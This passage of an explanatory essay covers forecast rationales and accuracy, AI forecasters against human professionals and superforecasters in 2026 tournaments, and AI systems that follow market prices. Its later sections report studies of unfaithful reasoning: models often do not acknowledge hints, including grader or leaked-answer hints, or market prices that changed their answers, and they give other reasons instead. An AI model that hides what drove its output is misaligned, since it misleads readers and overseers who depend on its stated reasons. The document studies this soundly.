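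When the researchers sorted single forecasts into nine equal groups by pattern score, accuracy differed mainly among the lowest groups. The lowest group was worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Above that, accuracy hardly changed from group to group. The scores were somewhat better at ranking people over a season, but they still distinguished weak forecasters from average ones more clearly than good forecasters from excellent ones.

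The most heavily weighted patterns help explain why. Forecasts tended to be poor when the writer expressed near-certainty or looked only for evidence on one side, and they tended to be good when the probability matched what the text said. These patterns are mostly checks for mistakes. Two forecasters who avoid the mistakes can still weigh the considerations differently, and 35 words rarely show that. Dan Schwarz, who hosted dozens of sessions in which top forecasters worked through questions in front of an audience, came to the similar view in 2024 that elite forecasters stood out mainly because they made far fewer big mistakes.

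De Groot had trouble telling a grandmaster's transcript from an expert's by its structure. Similarly, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than other trained people working in teams, but their written rationales were only slightly different. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues fitted a model to tell the two groups' rationales apart using features of the text. Given one rationale from each group, it would pick the superforecaster's about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

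### Comparison classes

One recurring difference was between what psychologists call the inside view, which considers only the case itself, and the outside view, which places the case in a comparison class, a set of similar cases that can supply a base rate. In 2019, forecasters in a later IARPA tournament considered whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range ballistic missile that summer. One took the inside view and wrote about Kim's personality and his need for attention. Another took the outside view and noted that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017.

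Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained a program to recognize comparison classes from words such as "last", "average" and "year". In the 2011 to 2015 tournament, people who used comparison classes more in their rationales were more accurate. The correlation was .32, the highest of any text feature in the study. In the 2019 tournament, where the forecasters were online workers, the correlation was only .18. Accurate forecasters also used "however" more often, meaning that they weighed conflicting considerations instead of listing reasons for only one side.

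This kind of reasoning is especially easy to check, since a reader can look up past launches and count them. But the forecaster still has to choose the reference class. The base rate is zero if we count only the months since the last launch in 2017, but high if we include the earlier years of frequent testing. A forecaster who gives a base rate without defending the choice of class has left out much of the judgement.

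Forecasters' own reports of using the method also seem unreliable. In the tournament's last year, forecasters ticked a box to say whether they had considered a comparison class. Their answers correlated only weakly (.29) with the program's analysis of their rationales, and predicted accuracy less well than that analysis did (.15 against .33). The program makes mistakes too, so this doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong about themselves, but it suggests that asking people how they reasoned can't replace examining what they wrote.

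It seems easier to teach forecasters to write like good forecasters than to make them more accurate. The Good Judgment Project randomly chose some forecasters for training in probability. Among newcomers in the last three seasons, the 214 with training used more statistics and facts in their rationales than the 199 without it, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. The 2022 analysis, which covered more people, did find a small gain in accuracy from training. The project also told some forecasters that it would judge them on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines. They wrote about 21 more words per rationale, but their accuracy improved by less than half as much as it did with training.

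### Readers reward length

In the tournament's final season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. These raters had already made their own forecasts on the same questions and had a checklist of good practices. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales and found a correlation of .07 between the ratings and accuracy, so the ratings accounted for about half a percent of the variation in accuracy. GPT-4o's pattern scores for the same rationales correlated with accuracy at .23.

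The ratings correlated much more strongly with length (.62 with the square root of the word count, which gives more weight to going from 20 words to 40 than from 200 to 220). Yet length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of single forecasts. Raters also liked facts, which are associated with accuracy, but gave them too much weight. They barely penalized extreme confidence, one of the clearest warning signs of an inaccurate forecast. They also often disagreed with each other. When the researchers reduced the scale to high or low, pairs agreed only 69% of the time.

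The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human raters, because GPT-4o saw each forecaster's probability and they did not. Only the model could therefore detect a mismatch between the probability and the words, and how well the two matched had the largest positive weight in the main analysis. Readers also did better in the newer experiment, where participants rated how much each rationale helped them update their own forecasts. Those ratings correlated at .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly above the .16 for the pattern scores. But the length of a rationale still predicted its ratings better than any of the sixty patterns did.

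Schwartz et al. (2017) found another bias in an earlier study of the same tournament, *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*. Forecasters preferred comments that mentioned business dealings and material things, although these comments were no more useful in practice.

Machine-written explanations have a similar effect on people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from three older language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Changing the style of explanation may not be enough to fix this. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares four explanation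 conditions and reports no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. However, people's estimates did improve when Steyvers and colleagues made the wording of each explanation reflect how confident the model was.

AI rationales tend to be long and full of facts, the two features that human raters rewarded most, so anyone who judges an AI forecaster by its rationales should be careful. Readers can still reject bad forecasts by looking for a probability that doesn't fit the argument, certainty without evidence, or a missing comparison class. But if two systems both pass these checks, preferring the one with the more impressive rationale is close to guessing, and their scores on past questions are a better guide.

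Even the rejection test may work less well on machines. Karvetski and colleagues derived their patterns from human forecasters, some of whom wrote a careless sentence and moved on. A language model can easily produce base rates and "howevers" for every question, so a weak system may show few of the signs that identify a weak human forecaster. A separate problem is that the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

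### The crowd has no reasons

The crowd median, which the researchers used as their benchmark, is a forecast without a rationale. Suppose eleven people forecast whether a government will fall, and the middle answer is 30%. Whoever gave that answer may have written down reasons, but those reasons don't explain why the median is 30%. It is 30% because five people gave lower numbers and five gave higher ones, perhaps for contradictory reasons. If a few of the others changed their minds, the median could move even though the person in the middle had learned nothing new.

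The median of the previous 11 forecasts was hard to beat, though it had no argument behind it. In the main sample, 48% of forecasts did worse than this median, 43% did better and 9% tied. Many of the best human forecasts are medians or averages like this one, so people could only partly follow the reasoning behind the most accurate human forecasts well before language models arrived.

Reasons can still help people combine forecasts. Suppose three advisers each say there is a 70% chance that a fugitive is in a certain house. If they started from even odds and each relied on separate evidence, the combined chance is about 93%. If all three read the same report, the chance is still 70%. The advisers give the same numbers in both cases, so anyone combining their forecasts needs their reasons to know which case applies.

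### Reasons or a track record

Schwarz argued in 2024 that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers, and that tournaments waste most of this value. Competitors face dozens of questions and are rewarded only for accuracy, so they have little time for each question and no incentive to explain their reasoning. Some forecasters told him they spent longer preparing to present a forecast to an audience than they would on a typical tournament question with large prizes.

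Schwarz most wanted simple models that a reader can adjust. For a bill in Congress, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of passing in committee, 70% in the House and 50% in the Senate, each assuming the previous step succeeds. Together these give 21%. A reader who knows the Senate better can change the last number to 80% and get 34%, but couldn't make that adjustment if given only the 21%. The example holds even though Schwarz had a commercial interest in this view, since FutureSearch was building a system to produce such models.

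The main reply is that a good track record can justify trust even when the forecaster gives no reasons. Most people who take an umbrella because a forecast gives an 80% chance of rain don't know how the forecaster arrived at that number, and they don't need to. Explanations also take time to write. Bare numbers can still show when opinion has shifted, or where two groups disagree and a discussion would be worthwhile. Some people may want rationales because they distrust the forecasts, and an AI-written rationale might not change that.

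Which side is right depends on what the reader wants to do. A track record is enough for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A campaign manager who hears that the candidate has a 40% chance needs to know which voters are undecided and why, because the manager wants to improve that chance. Schwarz's two positions are also in tension. If, as he later predicted, AI forecasters reach accurate conclusions that readers can't make sense of, customers will get better numbers but lose much of what he considered more valuable.

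Track records are also weakest for rare disasters, where the stakes may be highest. Schwarz noted that even after years of tournaments, forecasters struggle to collect enough resolved questions to learn to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. If someone gives 0.1% on 300 unrelated questions when the true risk is 1% each time, there is still about a 5% chance that none of the events happens and the record looks perfect. Few people have answered 300 such questions, so for risks this small a reader has to rely mostly on the forecaster's reasons.

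## AI forecasters in the 2026 tournaments: what a score can show

Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can still learn from a list of results who the best players are. Forecasting scores would likewise show that an AI forecaster had become superhuman, even if nobody could follow its reasoning, provided it had answered enough questions. In 2026, the best AI forecasters caught up with the best people on short-term questions, or came very close. No tournament has yet shown that they are better.

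### Professionals against bots

The cleanest comparison comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers January to April 2026. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their track records and clear rationales, and they answered 99 of the questions the bots answered. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' numbers. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on these 99. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

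The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened and p is the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The last column shows each season's average score as a single forecast.

| Season | Bot team's average score | If the professionals gave 70% to what happened, the bots gave |
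|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer figure with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 93.5% of the time. Either team could still be much better than the other, because the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The spring range was narrower, from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, so the spring result is better evidence that the teams are close, even though its gap was larger.

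Luck can't explain the improvement since mid-2025, when Metaculus estimated that the AI forecasters were between 11.41 and 28.63 points behind. Part of the improvement seems to come from the procedures that developers build around the models. Metaculus enters simple bots that search the news and answer a standard prompt. The best of these came 2nd of 96 in mid-2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

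The parity also holds only for a team of the best bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. In a ranking of individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

### An open contest

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten reported that in spring 2026, people came first and second and an AI from the company Preseen came third. In September, an AI won the Cup for the first time and another came second, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

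People held second and third place on 20 August, while the contest was still open, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen but describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head competitions. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close. The next Cup won't settle the matter this year, because Metaculus (2026) lists it as running until 1 January 2027.

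### Parity with the forecasters of 2024

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions are either "dataset questions", which software generates from public statistics such as share prices, or "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In November 2025, Alur and colleagues reported that Bridgewater's system had matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price. But combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone, so the forecasts contained information that the price did not.

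By July 2026, several systems had reached the superforecasters' level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. In a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

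The institute cautions that the margins of error overlap so much that the results fit parity better than a machine lead, and that the rankings may shift as more questions resolve. It last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with a system answering new questions in 2026, and it warns that this becomes less reliable with time. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the anchor for the scale had moved, even though their adjusted score hadn't changed since July 2024.

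Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objected strongly. In *Not So Fast*, it complains that the AI systems are being compared with a snapshot of forecasts from people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally work in teams, discuss each question and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment also objects to questions such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. This counts as a market question, but a sports database will supply the answer, and it isn't the sort of thing a government or company pays to know. The company adds that no one has checked whether the top systems are partly copying market prices.

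FutureEval avoids two of these problems. Its professionals compete again each season and can talk to each other, and they still finished roughly level with the bots in 2026. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's professionals as leading "by a large margin" in every competition, but that is no longer true. The complaint about updating is stronger, because FutureEval scores the forecast that stands when a question closes, after three days at most, and so gives no credit for skill at revising a forecast over several months.

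ForecastBench also lets developers enter many systems. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some forecasters thought this gave AI an unfair advantage. They have a point, because the best score among many entries is usually due partly to luck as well as skill.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 to replace the old baseline. No results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, Scott Alexander was still citing the July comparison as evidence of parity.

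### How many questions it takes

Suppose an event's true chance is 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70% and still expects a Brier score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Someone who says 60% expects

0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22.

An error of ten percentage points therefore worsens the score by only 0.01 on average. Luck matters far more on any single question. If the event happens, the perfect forecaster scores better by 0.07, and if it doesn't, the other forecaster scores better by 0.13. The standard deviation of this difference, a measure of how far it typically falls from its average, is about 0.09. It varies across real questions, so 0.1 is a reasonable round figure.

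Over n independent questions, the luck in the average shrinks to 0.1/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. By convention, they start to take a gap seriously when it reaches about two standard errors. A gap of 0.01 does so when

0.01 = 2 × 0.1/√n, which gives n = 400.

Even then the perfect forecaster would pass the test only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. It would need about 800 questions to pass four times out of five.

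Smaller errors are harder to detect. Halving an error halves the effect of luck on the score gap but cuts the average gap to a quarter, so detecting the error takes four times as many questions.

| Size of the error | Average cost in Brier score | Questions for two standard errors | Questions to detect it four times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.04 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 400 | 800 |
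| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

About one time in four, the perfect forecaster would finish behind the one who always says 60% on the Cup's fifty questions. Scores on fifty questions can still identify bad forecasters, but they can't rank the good ones.

Fewer questions make the problem worse. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. (Both figures count Alaska, which was still too close to call, as a Democratic win.) In Iowa, superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance, and Polymarket gave him 43%. He won, but if he had narrowly lost, the superforecasters' lead would have fallen from 0.015 to about 0.004. A national swing also moves many races in the same direction,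 so the 16 races amount to fewer than 16 independent tests.

FutureEval uses a different score, but the same reasoning applies. Its margin of error in spring implies that luck moved the score on a typical question by about 18 points. With that much luck involved, a real gap of 0.26 points would reach two standard errors only after nearly 20,000 questions, or about 200 seasons. In mid-2025, 96 questions were more than enough to detect a gap of 20 points.

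Tournament scores would show a large AI lead over human forecasters within a season or two, but might take years to show a small one. If AI forecasters become superhuman by a small margin, nobody may be able to say when it happened.

### Is there room above the best people?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, and they think there is very little room to improve on those people's forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that machines far outperform people at chess because human slowness matters there, and that few real-world tasks are like this. They call most of the remaining error in forecasting elections and similar events "irreducible", and expect teams of people with simple automated tools to be especially hard to beat.

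Schwarz, by contrast, expects AI to find patterns that are "totally beyond humans to notice", as he put it in The Transcript Desk's interview.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses another argument for a low ceiling, based on a 2010 study. Daniel Reeves, a coauthor, argues that AI may level off near the human level. The study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6% on football games and box office receipts. If a crowd with money at stake adds so little, there may have been little room to improve the forecasts.

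Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep games unpredictable, because nobody would watch if the result were obvious. Geopolitics has no such rules, and forecasters have already done better there. In the sports data, the best forecasts beat a constant 50% by 0.04 in Brier score, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13. This shows that the limit for sports doesn't apply to geopolitics, but the scores don't show how much better forecasts can get.

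Part of the disagreement is about what "irreducible" means. The chance of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. An election may be close to a coin toss for someone who has read ten articles but much more predictable for someone who has read every local poll. De Neufville reports that Preseen's agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travel. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour, and now thinks that hard-to-explain judgement matters less in forecasting than it once seemed to. On this view, people rely on judgement partly because they don't have time for the full analysis.

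Wider reading, like greater consistency, could make AI forecasters superhuman even if their reasoning stayed familiar. A reader could follow every step and check any source, but wouldn't have had time to find them all. If AI forecasters outscored humans, that would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it wouldn't show that Schwarz is right about hidden patterns.

### What the next two years should show

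Narayanan and Kapoor set no deadline, but their view implies that the best bots will stay roughly level with good human teams through 2028, even as the underlying models improve. If Schwarz is right, the bots should take a growing lead, and by about mid-2027 some of their accurate forecasts should come with rationales readers can't understand. Alexander expects the pattern to become clear in a year or two, and gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best people.

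Alexander also roughly estimates how far the best possible AI could outperform prediction markets. For events that a market put at 50% and that then happened, this AI would have given an average probability of 54% if its advantage over markets resembles their advantage over simple statistical models. The average would have been 62% if its advantage resembles that of chess programs over human champions. Alexander describes some of the inputs as napkin math.

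Gains of this size would be detectable with enough questions. Suppose a forecaster answers either 64% or 36% on toss-up questions and is right about the chances. The average probability it gives to events that happen will be about 54%, since 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%. Its expected Brier score is about 0.02 better than the market's, and a test with fewer than 400 such questions would detect this difference four times out of five. For the 62% estimate, about 100 would be enough. At about 100 shared questions a season, FutureEval should produce some 600 in two years. Most won't be toss-ups, so the 62% gain will probably be detectable by the end of 2028, but the 54% gain may not be.

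Even a statistically clear lead might not settle the argument if it were small. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as probabilities that are consistently a little too high or too low. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information, so if bots and professionals stay level, it may be partly because the professionals have the same tools.

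### Questions outside the tournaments

Almost all of this evidence concerns questions that resolve within a few months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean toward the shortest horizons and toward dataset questions. Over a month, the best guess is often that little will change, and a system that reads the news carefully will do well. Assuming little change and reading the news don't help much with a question like Alexander's about colds in 2040.

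Waiting doesn't solve the problem because, as Schwarz points out, the results of a year-long tournament describe systems that are a year out of date by the time it ends. FutureSearch therefore tests models mostly on past questions, giving them only a snapshot of the internet from some months ago. The company evaluated Claude Fable this way within a day of its release. But the outcome may already be in a model's training data, and a snapshot a few months old can only be used to test forecasts a few months ahead.

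Answering conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, is a separate skill. Some of these questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime, matter most to people making decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) appeared, and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had probably improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

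Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. Suppose the economy tends to be worse in years after the Democrats win Congress. Their victory might hurt the economy, or a weak economy might help them win and then continue. To know which, we would need to see the same year with the other party in power, and no tournament can score that.

Unprecedented events are harder still to forecast. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Earlier in 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. In November an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). One such surprise is weak evidence of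 bad forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But years of misses in the same direction suggest that a good record on elections and share prices doesn't carry over to a field where the past is a poor guide.

### Running the same world a thousand times

Researchers can rerun a computer game from the same point, unlike the real events of 2026. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) run a simulated world to a certain point, save it, and give a language model a written report of its state and history. They ask the model for probabilities of what will happen next, then run the saved world forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city has a particular disaster in 200 of those runs, the true chance of that disaster was about 20%.

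This removes most of the luck from the score. Lee and colleagues can compare the forecast f with the true chance q and score it by (f − q)². In the earlier example, where the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% scores 0.01 worse on average than one who says 70%, and it takes hundreds of questions to detect that difference from real outcomes. With 1,000 replays, the estimate of the true chance is typically off by only about 1.4 percentage points, so a single question is enough to show that 60% was too low. It still takes many questions to learn whether someone is a good forecaster in general, but each question now provides much more information.

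Replays also make it possible to measure how likely rare events are. Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, and picked out 940 questions about events with a true chance of at most 5%. All 24 models overestimated these risks. The average true chance was 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. No model beat a rule of always forecasting 5%, though that rule relied on knowing the range of the true chances.

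For conditional questions, the researchers used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game based on *Civilization*. They ran eight games among five computer-controlled civilizations to turn 60, then continued each game in 1,000 different ways. After a model gave a probability, they told it one true fact about later events and asked again. When the fact should have changed the answer by more than five points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved by the wrong amount, and on average their new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. The models' difficulty with conditional questions was therefore more in judging how much a fact should change a forecast than in judging the direction of the change.

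The team used a disease simulator called Starsim to test forecasts of cause and effect. In each simulated region of 5,000 people, an epidemic had been spreading for 20 days. The models forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of people received a vaccine on day 21, and the researchers ran the simulation under each condition to get the correct answers. Every model with a full set of answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. On the simpler task of forecasting the epidemic without vaccination, however, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the report.

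Some of these results probably understate what AI forecasters can do. The researchers tested single models, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings, without the research agents and repeated drafts that tournament systems use. The models also saw only a written report, while the replays started from the complete state of the game. No model beat the base rates on Freeciv questions with a true chance between 5% and 95%, but the base rates drew on other games that the models hadn't seen.

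It is harder to say how much a game can show about forecasting the real world. In both settings, the models set their high-end estimates too low. When they forecast Freeciv quantities 150 turns ahead, the outcome exceeded a figure it should have exceeded at most a quarter of the time in 56% of cases. On historical American measles data, at 20 weeks, this happened in 82% of cases. Models that did well in the simulations also tended to do well on FutureEval (a correlation of 0.90), but the correlation with the institute's own ForecastBench was only 0.37. A game with known rules also can't reproduce the kind of surprise that makes 2040 hard to forecast. Lee and colleagues suggest hiding some of the rules to test whether models can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

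The tournaments scored only language models, so the results can't show whether any model is superhuman at forecasting these worlds. Testing that would require people to answer the same questions from the same reports. IARPA proposed something close to this in 2017, in which forecasters would read reports of *Civilization* games that computers had played.

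## Forecasts copied from market prices: when the stated reasons are not the cause

In autumn 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench's market questions was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February, even though the ranking included several newer models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the benchmark's prompt for each of these questions included a recent market price, and GPT-4.5 copied it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap was half a percentage point.

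The correlation alone wouldn't prove copying, since any competent forecaster will be close to the market price when that price is near 0% or 100%. *The copier line* reports that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of one of those extremes. The exact matches are harder to explain without copying. Still, copying was reasonable for GPT-4.5, because it had no access to the news and the price reflected the views of many people who did.

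Bastani and colleagues don't report what reasons GPT-4.5 gave for these forecasts. If it wrote that it was following the market, a reader could have discounted the forecasts. If it wrote about troop movements and treaty deadlines instead, those reasons probably didn't produce the forecasts.

### What the price was worth

*The copier line*, a pseudonymous paper from August 2026, examined 423,396 resolved market forecasts. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correction for the 527 tests. This comparison used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days after the price shown in the prompt. The results were similar against the older price. Of the 273 entries in the published ranking, 204 scored no higher than they would have by submitting that price unchanged.

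ForecastBench also ran its own simple models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill therefore came from the price, and their departures from it seem to have made their forecasts slightly worse.

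The top entries may work differently. Several of them came within half a percentage point of the market price on 40% to 67% of questions, but their developers don't publish their prompts, and a system could also get close to the market price through its own research. Bridgewater's system evidently does some research, because when Alur and colleagues combined its forecasts with the market price, the result was better than the price alone, and a pure copy would have added nothing.

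### Relying on the market and saying so

In July 2026, the Financial Times compared how well an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, with controls to keep out later information. According to Good Judgment's description of the test, the AI was about as accurate as the market. The AI's rationales gave the reason. Its rationale for the April 2026 meeting said that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it named two of these trackers, Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which turns futures prices into probabilities of a rate change.

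Good Judgment considers this a weakness. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at first below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast is weak evidence, and moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 when the event happens. Financial Times columnist Harford (2026) reports only that AI systems match the market on rate decisions (*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

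An AI's admission that it copied a market price is useful to readers, whatever it shows about the system's judgement. If the market is at 92% and the AI at 91%, readers know that they have only one opinion. Without the admission, they could mistake the two figures for independent forecasts. People can disclose their reliance on a price too. The superforecasters in ForecastBench's 2024 round had also seen market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

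A study of the 2026 football World Cup found something closer to silent copying. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI systems search the web and forecast each of the 104 matches about a day before kick-off. All four systems' probabilities followed the betting odds closely, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, and none had a better Brier score than the odds. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the market in every forecast, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 12% of its forecasts. In the others, it wrote about things like attacking threat, defensive organisation and recent form.

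Gemini may have used the odds without mentioning them, or it may have reached similar numbers by working from the same facts as the bookmakers. Its forecasts followed the odds a little more loosely than the other systems' did, which fits the second explanation slightly better. Mentioning the market doesn't prove reliance on it either, since Claude cited it every time and still placed 58% of its bets against the favourite. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), which labels 1,456 forecast rationales by the factors they mention, warns that these labels don't establish what influenced the forecasts. Finding that out requires changing the odds a system is shown and checking whether its forecasts change.

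### Changing the price and nothing else

In an invented example of such a test, a researcher asks an AI forecaster whether a coalition government will fall by June, and gives it some news articles and a market price of 30%. The forecaster answers 31%. Its stated reasons are that the coalition has a small majority, that two members have threatened to leave, and that governments in this position often last until the summer. The researcher then changes the price to 50%, changes nothing else, and starts a fresh run. The forecaster now answers 50% and gives the same reasons.

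The price rose by 20 points and the forecast by 19, so 95% of the change in the price carried over to the forecast. (*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a similar index, calculated with logarithms, to measure how far a model's estimate moves when the number it has seen changes.) The stated reasons were the same in both runs, so they can't explain the rise.

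The stated reasons may still have had some influence. Without the threats to leave, the forecasts might have been 20% and 39%. The researcher could check by removing the article about the threats and running the test again. It is reasonable for the forecast to follow the price, since a market price is good evidence. The problem is that the system didn't mention the price, so anyone who read only one of the two rationales would think that the small majority and the two rebels had produced the number.

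One pair of runs isn't enough, because an AI forecaster's answer to the same question varies from run to run. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ran one system eight times on each of 200 hard questions and found a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs. Two single runs would then typically differ by about 11 points (8 × √2) even with identical input, so a gap of 19 could be luck. With ten runs at each price, the two averages would typically differ by only about 3.6 points (8 × √(2/10)) by chance, so a gap of 19 would be very hard to explain as luck.

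ForecastBench's paired runs cover half of this test. They show that the price changed the forecasts, but *The copier line* compares only the scores, not the written reasons. In a similar experiment on another benchmark, Prophet Arena, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025) gave models market data, news, both or neither for 100 events. On average, forecasts made with market data alone were only slightly less accurate than those made with both. A rationale can therefore discuss the news at length even if most of the forecast's accuracy comes from the price.

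### Do reasoning models admit what influenced them?

Researchers have run the full test on multiple-choice questions, with a hint in place of the market price. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues gave models six kinds of hints and, when a hint changed the answer, checked whether the model's reasoning trace acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

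In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model judged that 69.7% of the traces from these cases acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate varied with the type of hint and by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

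| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests the rate was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judging the same traces a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, which still left the hint unacknowledged in about one in six of the answers it influenced.

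Models acknowledged hints that looked like cheating more often than hints that appealed to authority or to the models' own earlier answers. A market price doesn't look like cheating and usually improves a forecast, so models may be more likely to leave it out of their stated reasons. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. One model's behavior on puzzles is weak evidence about forecasting, but the difference is large.

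Young also compared the traces with the final answers, using a cruder keyword search. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Part of this gap is expected, because answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short. But people who read AI forecasts usually see the final rationale, not the trace, so they may never learn about an influence that the trace records.

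### Which kind of task is forecasting?

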